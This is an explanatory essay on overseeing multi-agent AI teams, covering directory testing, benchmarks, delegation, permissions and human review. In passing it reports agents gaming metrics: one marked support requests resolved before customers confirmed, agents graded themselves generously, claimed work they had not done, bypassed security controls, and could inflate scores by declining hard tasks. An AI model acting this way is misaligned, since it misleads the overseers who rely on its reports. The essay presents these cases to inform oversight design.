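| Starting record | Answer score, Qwen3-32B | Answer score, Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33.6 | 15.1 |
| Empty | 34.9 | 14.9 |
| Shuffled | 33.6 | 14.4 |
| None; peers chosen at random | 31.6 | 13.8 |

The correct record raised the share of choices that went to another agent with a useful passage by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen and 4.1 for Gemma, compared with an empty record. It had no detectable effect on the answers, and the 95 per cent interval for that effect in Qwen ran from 3.2 points worse to 0.6 points better.

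This doesn't show that the record was useless, because the change in behaviour was small. In the Qwen runs, readers scored about 5 points higher when they read an agent with a useful passage instead of an irrelevant one. Redirecting 5 choices in 100 would therefore add about a quarter of a point per round, or less than a point over three rounds, which is too little for this experiment to detect.

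The shuffle was also incomplete. Of the 144 records learned about agents with useful passages, 47 were still assigned to such an agent afterwards, because each agent's record of itself stayed in place and the two well-informed agents could receive each other's records. A stricter test would give strong agents the estimates for weak ones and stop all updating until the test ends. Tools and permissions should stay correct. Otherwise, the orchestrator will assign tasks to agents that can't attempt them, and the correct directory will look more valuable than it is.

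The operator should compare token use as well as success rates. When Wang and colleagues removed the record of each model's test results from their system, the average score on three benchmarks fell by only 3 points, but token use rose from 2,360 to 6,011 per task. When they replaced the record with written descriptions of the models, the system used 4,737 tokens per task.

Detecting a small gain in success rate takes many tasks. Suppose that for every 100 tasks, the directory turns 10 failures into successes and 5 successes into failures. Even if both versions of the team attempt the same tasks, the operator needs about 460 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the five-point gain.

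### Quietly weakening a reliable agent

The tracking may pass all of these tests only because the agents haven't changed, so the operator should also run a drill in which a reliable agent gets worse without warning. The operator can put a smaller model behind the agent's name and leave the version in the directory unchanged, or have a program alter a fixed share of the agent's correct answers, which controls the failure rate exactly. The wrong answers should look plausible, because a crash is too easy to notice. The drill should use copies of old jobs so that the planted errors do no harm.

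The main measurement is how many tasks the orchestrator gives the weakened agent before switching to a better one. Suppose the mathematics agent's success rate falls from 85 to 50 per cent, and another agent would succeed 75 per cent of the time. The table shows when the mathematics agent's estimated success rate would fall below 75 per cent if successes and failures arrived at exactly the average rate.

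| How the directory counts results | Tasks before the estimate falls below 75% | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 80 earlier results | 31 | 8 |
| Equal weights, 800 earlier results | 319 | 80 |
| Decay factor of 0.98 | 17 | 4 |
| Decay factor of 0.9 | 4 | 1 |

The quickest method also causes the most false alarms. With a decay factor of 0.9, a healthy agent's estimate will often dip below 75 per cent by chance. The operator should repeat the drill without weakening the agent and count how often the orchestrator switches anyway.

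The calculation assumes that someone marks every task immediately. If the operator checks only one task in five, the 17 tasks become 85, and late results add more. The orchestrator may also keep using the agent after its estimate of the agent has fallen, so the drill should count the tasks the agent is actually assigned. Restoring the agent afterwards shows how long the orchestrator takes to give it back its work.

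Chu and colleagues ran a related test on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. After the agents had learned whom to consult, the researchers gave the useful passages to two agents that had previously received irrelevant ones. Teams that kept their old record scored 1.5 points lower than teams that started with an empty one. When the passages stayed with the same agents, the difference was 0.1 points.

The researchers had chosen the gap between these two differences as their main result. It was 1.4 points of harm, with an interval from 3.5 points of harm to 0.7 of benefit, so the experiment doesn't establish that the outdated record caused the harm. The result is also an average over 40 questions and doesn't measure how quickly trust changed. The reversed-reliability test, in which Gemini followed a usually reliable peer into error, has no later questions on which a model could recover.

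### What recent benchmarks can show

Public benchmarks can test parts of this process. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides software and data tasks among three agents and uses operating system permissions to keep them in their roles. The planner reads the full requirements but can't change any files. The executor does the work but sees only a short brief, and the verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence before approving or rejecting the result.

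Kim and colleagues also ran teams whose roles were set only by prompts. Their success rates were statistically indistinguishable from those of teams with enforced roles, but their verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times under enforced roles. You therefore can't always tell from a success rate whether one agent is doing another's job. If the orchestrator quietly redoes the mathematics agent's formulas, for instance, the team's successes are weak evidence that it chose the right mathematics agent.

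The verifiers approved 49 per cent of the submissions that failed the benchmark's own checks, counting only those on which they gave a verdict. If missing verdicts are counted as rejections, the figure falls to 22 per cent.

On average, the full team scored only 0.5 points higher than one agent with all the information and tools, a difference that could be due to chance. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the fifth of tasks where the single agent had scored lowest, and 6.8 to 10.1 points lower on the three-fifths where it had scored highest. Some of this contrast is probably due to chance, because the same single-agent runs were used both to sort the tasks and as the comparison. Operators reporting results by difficulty should sort the tasks using separate runs.

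*TeamBench* tests whether information reaches the agent that needs it. It doesn't test a directory, because every agent knows from the start what the others do and none has to work out whom to ask. On average, the planner's messages contained 79 per cent of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24 per cent appeared in the executor's commands and their outputs. The executor may have understood some terms without typing them, so the loss could be smaller than it appears.

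Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, make the agent find out who can help. In the title, "resolve" means to tell two models' success rates apart statistically. They gave four GPT models the same 18 customer-service tasks in three arrangements. In the first, the agent had all the company's tools. In the second, it had to go through a single assistant that was known to have them all. In the third, six simulated employees each had some of the knowledge and tools, didn't announce which, and never referred the agent to a colleague.

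| Who held the knowledge and tools | Average success | Pairs of models told apart |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 83% | 0 of 6 |
| One known assistant | 74% | 0 of 6 |
| Six employees with undisclosed roles | 45% | 5 of 6 |

With six employees, the weakest model succeeded 13 per cent of the time and the strongest 65 per cent, although they had done about equally well with direct access. A benchmark that gives an agent every tool may therefore reveal little about how well the agent will do when it has to find the right colleague. The counts of pairs are tentative, because Hsu and Lu chose that analysis after seeing the data, and 18 tasks can't reliably detect differences below about 20 points. A stricter analysis found that the gap widened for three pairs, all of which included the oldest model.

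The study also measured role identification, the share of necessary actions that the agent got the right employee to carry out. It ranged from 27 per cent for the weakest model to 75 per cent for the strongest. Every model contacted the right employee at least 62 per cent of the time, so much of the difficulty came after the agent had reached the right person. The simulated employees were also language models, and it's impossible to tell from the logs whether the agent asked badly or the employee answered badly.

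The arrangement with six employees changed several things at once, including the number of participants and their refusal to make referrals, so the drop from 74 to 45 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of a missing directory. Hsu and Lu propose adding a condition in which the agent receives a list of who can do what. This would allow a comparison with and without a directory, and a shuffled list would show whether the agent used its contents.

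### Why a questionnaire can't replace these tests

Lewis's questionnaire would measure the agents' stated trust in one another but not whether that trust was deserved, although giving it to every agent and averaging the ratings would be much quicker. A language model's credibility ratings are text it generates, so the wording of the prompt or a trained tendency to be agreeable could raise them whatever its colleagues' results. For example, the other agents might still rate the mathematics agent's credibility at 4.6 out of 5 after its success rate fell from 85 to 50 per cent in a drill.

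Versions of the questionnaire for people have the same limitation. *Transactive memory systems scale for couples* (2015) tested one on 397 people in relationships and found that answers were stable over two weeks, but someone can consistently trust a forgetful partner. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a version for people who work with generative AI that also asks about the AI's perceived ability to think and remember. The credibility score in *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) reflects how willing students are to rely on AI and how much they feel they need to check it. These scales can measure changes in attitude, but judging whether a change is justified requires data on how often the AI is right.

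Lewis and Herndon recommend direct measures for studying how a transactive memory system develops or works, and consider the questionnaire suitable when direct measurement is difficult. Direct measurement usually isn't difficult in an agent team, because software can log every request, answer and check. The questionnaire may still help an operator find agents whose stated trust doesn't match their behaviour, such as a coding agent that gives the mathematics agent the top score for credibility but recalculates everything that agent sends.

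## Overseeing work delegated to a team of agents

Tests show how well a directory works across many tasks, but the council must act on individual estimates. Before it borrows £1.4 million for new lamps, someone must be satisfied that the savings figure is sound and be able to explain it if it turns out wrong. That person needs to find out which agent did each part of the work, why the orchestrator chose that agent, what information it relied on, who checked the result and who is responsible for it.

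The provenance record already links each claim to its sources. To explain why an agent got a task, the log must also keep a copy of the agent's directory entry from when the task was assigned. If the mathematics agent's estimate has fallen from 85 to 60 per cent since the job, a reviewer who reads the current directory might think the orchestrator ignored a bad record. The log can't be used to determine who is responsible for the result, so the council has to name that person before the work starts.

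### What passes to an agent along with a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as splitting up work. Authority is permission to act, responsibility is the duty to do the task properly, and accountability means having to answer for the outcome.

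The retrieval agent can have authority to open the supply contracts and responsibility for finding the tariff, but accountability is harder to transfer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents are not accountable for their actions, however much work organizations shift to them. The council can replace the retrieval agent but can't recover £70,000 from it, so a person or a company has to answer for the agent's mistakes.

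That person also needs time to examine the work and the power to stop it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain of agents merely to absorb the blame for outcomes they can't control.

Their proposal would let an orchestrator delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the orchestrator should split the task until each part can be matched to an available check. The council can't verify an estimate of the savings until it has a year of bills, but it can compare a price with the tariff notice and recalculate the energy use from the inventory. Splitting doesn't make every task verifiable. For example, whether a lamp supplier will still be in business in ten years remains a matter of opinion even if the question is divided into parts.

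Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries can grow large enough to match agents to tasks, so they favour open markets in which agents bid for work and show certificates of their skills. A team of four doesn't need a market. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish an agent's reputation, which is its public record, from trust, which is the standard a delegator sets for a given task. The routing rule already makes this distinction by taking into account how bad a failure would be.

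### Checking work along a chain

Suppose the orchestrator gives the formula to an outside company's agent, which passes the algebra to an agent from a third company. The council has no contract with the third company and may not know it is involved. Under the proposal, the outside agent would check the algebra and send a signed report on it with its own work. The orchestrator would then check that work and confirm that the outside agent had verified the algebra. If the algebra was wrong, the council would claim against the company it hired, and that company would claim against its supplier.

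As with an agent card, the signature shows who vouched for the algebra, but it doesn't show how carefully they checked it. In *TeamBench*, verifiers approved about half of the failing submissions they judged. The orchestrator should therefore have someone recheck a random sample of the approved work. Even if 20 rechecked results contain no errors, the error rate among all approved results could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

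For long chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. An agent has no money of its own, so it can accept liability only if the company behind it has agreed to pay. Within the council's own team, the useful part of the rule is that an agent should stop and ask.

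Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments. Digital signatures and narrow permissions are well established, but the markets, automatic penalties, chains of signed reports and firebreaks have not been tested as ways to make delegated work more reliable. The researchers also suggest cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, which would let an agent keep its data private. Such a proof could confirm that the coding agent ran the savings program on the council's inventory, but not that the inventory was up to date.

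### Who may change the directory

The directory determines which agent gets work and when someone checks that work, so changing an entry can do as much damage as changing an answer. The operator should give each part of the directory a separate owner.

| Part of the directory | Who may change it |
|---|---|
| Results and competence estimates | The scoring program; a named person may correct a wrong mark and must give a reason |
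| Model versions and tools | The software that installs them |
| Documents each agent has opened | The logging software |
| Permissions | A named person, through the access-control system |
| Agents' opinions of each other | Any agent, under its own name and apart from the results |
| Scoring rules and limits for calling in a person | The operator, with a second person's approval |

A correction should leave the old entry visible. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell what the orchestrator knew when it made its choice.

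Agents shouldn't write their own scores, partly because they are overconfident and partly because they may exploit a score that brings them more work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected users' complaints about agents from Reddit. Some users reported agents that graded their own work too generously. In one case, a company measured a customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and the agent began marking requests as resolved before customers confirmed their problems were fixed.

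Agents shouldn't score each other. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a market, an agent could report false failures to damage a competitor. Sabotage is less of a concern in a team with one owner, but the coding agent could still misread a formula and sincerely blame the mathematics agent for the error.

Even when scores are recorded accurately, an agent can also inflate its own by accepting only easy work. An agent that succeeds at 95 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones would score 77.5 per cent on an even mixture, but 95 per cent if it turned down the hard tasks. Recording easy and hard tasks separately prevents this, and the log should also count refusals.

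### Why a good score should not widen permissions

Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to undo if its reputation score is above a set level. For high-stakes work, they would grant access only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. They aim to avoid needless delays, but a reputation score is a poor basis for granting permissions even for routine tasks.

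Suppose the mathematics agent writes 1,000 formulas a year and gets 99 per cent right. As long as it is only allowed to propose formulas, someone can still stop the ten wrong ones. If it is also allowed to publish the savings figures because of its score, those ten errors will be published too and do more harm, even though the agent is no less competent. The score also comes from ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show what the agent would do if a document contained malicious instructions.

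A person who has considered the worst outcome can use the score as one reason to widen a permission. They could also approve a narrow rule in advance, such as letting any agent with a good record read published council minutes. Reducing permissions is safer to automate than widening them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cancelling an agent's access when its score drops suddenly. A false alarm causes only a delay while someone investigates.

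Permissions can also leak from one agent to another. If the coding agent isn't allowed to open the supply contracts, it could ask the retrieval agent to open them, and the retrieval agent might treat the request as legitimate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends two safeguards. An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs, and the system should check authority again at every sensitive action. A single check at the start would miss a permission withdrawn partway through the job.

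### When a person should step in

The routing rule shows when an agent's estimated competence is low enough that a person should do the task instead. Suppose the agent costs 1 per task, the council engineer costs 40 and is always right, and a failure costs 400. The agent is then the better choice only if it succeeds more than 90.25 per cent of the time. The estimates below add the usual one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed results.

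| Agent's record | Estimate (95% interval) | What the orchestrator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 68 right in 80 | 84% (76–91%) | Ask the engineer |
| 19 right in 20 | 91% (76–99%) | Use the agent, but have the engineer work out the first few answers too |
| 190 right in 200 | 95% (91–97%) | Use the agent |

With 19 successes in 20 trials, the estimate is just above the limit, but the evidence is thin. Using the agent alone has an expected cost of about 37, compared with 41 for using both. If the same kind of task will come up often, using both is worth the extra 4 because it provides another trial and protects against an error.

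A person needs to resolve a dispute between agents when their sources don't settle it and the answer would change the decision. A disagreement over whether a figure is 28 or 21 pence qualifies, because the difference changes the annual savings by £70,000. Irreversible actions, such as signing a loan, should need a person's approval whatever the directory contains.

### One estimate from assignment to review

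The following invented log covers the savings estimate for the borrowing decision. The council has set the limit for this job at 90 per cent, as in the example above.

| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Job system | Energy manager starts the job and answers for the estimate; agents may not send anything outside the team |
| 9:03 | Routing program | Retrieval agent to find the tariff, as the best at finding documents; 14 right in 20 at reading tables, so coding agent to read the price separately |
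| 9:06 | Retrieval agent | 28 pence a unit; tariff notice, page 2, first price column |
| 9:07 | Coding agent | 21 pence a unit; same page, second price column; has not seen the other answer |
| 9:08 | Checking program | Both prices are on the page; dispute affects savings by £70,000 a year; sent to energy manager |
| 9:31 | Energy manager | Opened page 2; chose 21 pence because the lamps run at night |
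| 9:32 | Routing program | Mathematics agent, version 4, to derive the formula; 68 right in 80, below the limit, so engineer to derive it too |
| 9:35 | Coding agent | A million fewer units a year, from the inventory dated 2 November |
| 9:36 | Checking program | Second run of the calculation gives the same total |
| 9:38 | Mathematics agent | Formula submitted; savings of £210,000 a year |
| 11:10 | Council engineer | Same formula, derived without seeing the agent's |
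| 11:25 | Energy manager | Approved the estimate for the council's report |

Afterwards, the scoring program records that the retrieval agent failed at reading tables and the coding agent succeeded, with the energy manager's decision as evidence. It also records that the mathematics agent's formula was correct, with the engineer's answer as evidence.

The logged reasons for choosing each agent come from the routing program, which applied the rule. If a language model had made the choice, its explanation might be plausible but not the real reason. Reid and colleagues caution in the Australian report that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it follows, but they still consider that reasoning worth reading.

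Suppose the bills a year later show savings of only £189,000. A reviewer works backwards from the £210,000 estimate and finds that the price and formula were right, but the lamps saved 900,000 units instead of a million. Using the log, the reviewer traces the error to the inventory of 2 November, which still listed some old lamps that the council had already replaced. The checking program had repeated the calculation, but nobody had compared the inventory with the lamps in the streets.

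The reviewer can now see what went wrong. The coding agent correctly used the file it received, so the error shouldn't lower its score. The department that maintains the inventory needs to correct it, and the energy manager has to explain why the estimate relied on it. For the next job, the operator should add a check of a random sample of lamps.

### What people know about the agents they use

The energy manager settled the price dispute because the log showed both answers and she knew when the lamps were on. People often have less information than this. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI for work such as writing, programming and research. The participants had learned what the AI was good at but felt it knew little about their own expertise. It learned some of this during a conversation but lost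 it when they started another.

The participants credited the AI with expertise but still checked its work. They trusted it to improve the wording of text they had already vetted, but doubted the new facts it supplied. Several relied more readily on colleagues, and one assumed that a supervisor must be right because he was much smarter. Meske and colleagues suggest that people's mental directories of AI systems include "trust markers" that indicate when to verify an answer. An agent team's directory can serve the same purpose with the rule that a second reader must check the retrieval agent's table readings.

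This small study relied on what people said about themselves and didn't measure whether they checked the right answers. Systems that keep memories between conversations may also have more information about their users than the systems these participants described.

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses in 45 teams of four, each treating a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. The AI was a ventilator that adjusted itself to the patient, not a language model. The researchers coded what team members did and tested whether one action directly followed another more or less often than chance would predict. A score above 1.96 means that the sequence was significantly more common than chance would predict, and a score below −1.96 means that it was significantly rarer.

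| What happened next | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| New hypothesis after consulting the AI | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Someone voiced a doubt after consulting the AI | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| New hypothesis after asking a colleague | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Someone voiced a doubt after asking a colleague | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The better teams differed in what they did after consulting the ventilator. They didn't consult it significantly more often, which suggests that giving people access to an AI's information isn't enough. The evidence is stronger for voicing doubts than for new hypotheses, where the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The study can't show that these habits made teams perform better. The negative scores for colleagues may mean only that one question to a colleague tended to lead to another.

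All the participants had worked with the ventilator for at least six months, so they had had time to learn what information it could provide. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* warns that information held by an AI may never come up if clinicians don't know to ask for it. The energy manager would face the same problem if the retrieval agent had read about a penalty for ending the old lighting contract and nobody asked about penalties.

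People also have to recognize failures. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 reports of agents carrying out tasks in ways their users hadn't expected or wanted. They sorted these into 23 types, then asked 73 experienced users to rate some of them. Users tended to expect the more serious types to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). The serious types that they expected to be hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking major steps without asking, claiming work that the agent hadn't done and giving sub-agents too much power.

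The ratings are opinions about how noticeable a failure would be, not measurements of how often people notice it. Only 1 of 14 people said they had experienced an agent exposing private information, but others may have had leaks they didn't notice.

Memory is also an unreliable guide. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure when asked to recall one without prompting, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Excessive flattery or apology had been encountered by 13 of 16 people, but nobody mentioned it unprompted. An operator who asks staff whether the agents have caused any problems will therefore hear about only some of them, and should give staff concrete examples to compare with their experience.

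### What the Australian guidance recommends

Reid and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on finding and measuring risks when one organization controls every agent. They argue that agents that are safe separately may not be safe together, because they can pass errors to one another or make the same ones. They don't cover human oversight in depth, but warn that managers will need new skills, may trust reliable systems too much and may forget how to do the work they supervise.

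For a team under one organization, the August 2026 report also recommends logging every action and handover, giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, and linking that identity to a named owner. If two copies of the coding agent share an identity, a reviewer can't tell which one changed a file. Shutting down an orchestrator should also shut down any agents it has started, and each agent should have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

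People also need the power to stop agents. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which one agent invented a contact list of 93 people and another created an empty file for it. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The search ended only when a person stepped in.

If the council's team includes an agent controlled by an outside company, the council's own rules don't cover the whole team. The report recommends a shared agreement on matters such as each party's obligations, the set-up of its agents, disputes and liability. For the street-lamp team, the agreement should require the company to announce model changes and provide the logs a reviewer would need. On the open internet, where no common agreement exists, the report recommends distrusting other agents by default and verifying every exchange.

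The Australian report and *Intelligent AI Delegation* both recommend narrowing permissions at each handover, matching human review to the stakes, and recording who delegated what. They differ most on accountability, which the Australian report assigns to named people, while *Intelligent AI Delegation* often describes agents as if they could accept liability themselves. For a council, naming people is more practical.

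Researchers at the Gradient Institute wrote both Australian reports with support from the same government department, so the reports don't independently confirm each other. The 2026 report states that it doesn't commit the government to any course of action. It draws on published research and consultation with industry, not on a trial of the recommended controls, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well the controls work.

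### Do more records help?

A long log can make poor work look carefully checked. The street-lamp log had two calculations, an independent formula and an approval, which would have reassured a reviewer who counted the checks, but everyone relied on the same outdated inventory.

Records can also become misleading while remaining accurate. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, argue that people and agents can share all their records and still lack a common basis for action, because the meaning of a record changes as the work moves on. The energy manager's choice of 21 pence will stay in the log after the council signs a new electricity contract, and an agent might reuse it. The entry should therefore include the tariff and dates it applies to. Lindley and colleagues base their argument on earlier research, their own experience and studies of two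 teams, and haven't yet tested their proposed framework.

More records also take more time to read. If a reviewer has six hours a day and needs ten minutes to examine each decision properly, they can review 36 decisions a day. If the agents produce 200, the reviewer has less than two minutes for each and may start approving them out of habit. Tomašev and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval have this effect, and the Australian report describes the same danger.

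The usual response is to send people fewer decisions. The Australian report recommends letting automatic rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, and setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The council's reviewer could examine the highest-stakes decisions and a small random sample of the rest to check whether the automatic rules were missing errors.

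Better presentation may also help. Mittal and colleagues argue that users reading raw logs have to work out for themselves how each action relates to the task. They suggest previewing important work before it starts, grouping actions by goal and showing direct evidence of the result, such as screenshots. The energy manager could get a single page with the savings figure, the claims it depends on and a list of anything nobody has checked. That list would have drawn attention to the inventory. These suggestions are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

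An operator can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the decisions they receive, as the Australian report recommends. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the detection rate is 70 per cent, with an interval from 48 to 85. At that rate, if 5 in every 100 estimates were wrong, the reviewer would still approve 1.5 of them on average. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. The operator must withdraw the planted errors before anyone acts on them. Running the test once with the full log and once with the one-page summary would show which helps reviewers more.

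The report also recommends asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished job from its records. They should be able to explain what happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. If several reviewers can't do this for the street-lamp job, the log should be reorganized rather than lengthened.

Reviewers who never do the work themselves may lose the ability to judge it. The Australian report and Tomašev and colleagues both suggest keeping some tasks for people. Having the council engineer derive one formula in 20, at a cost of 40 each, adds about 2 to the average cost per task. If the mathematics agent attempts the same formulas, each attempt also adds a trial to the directory.
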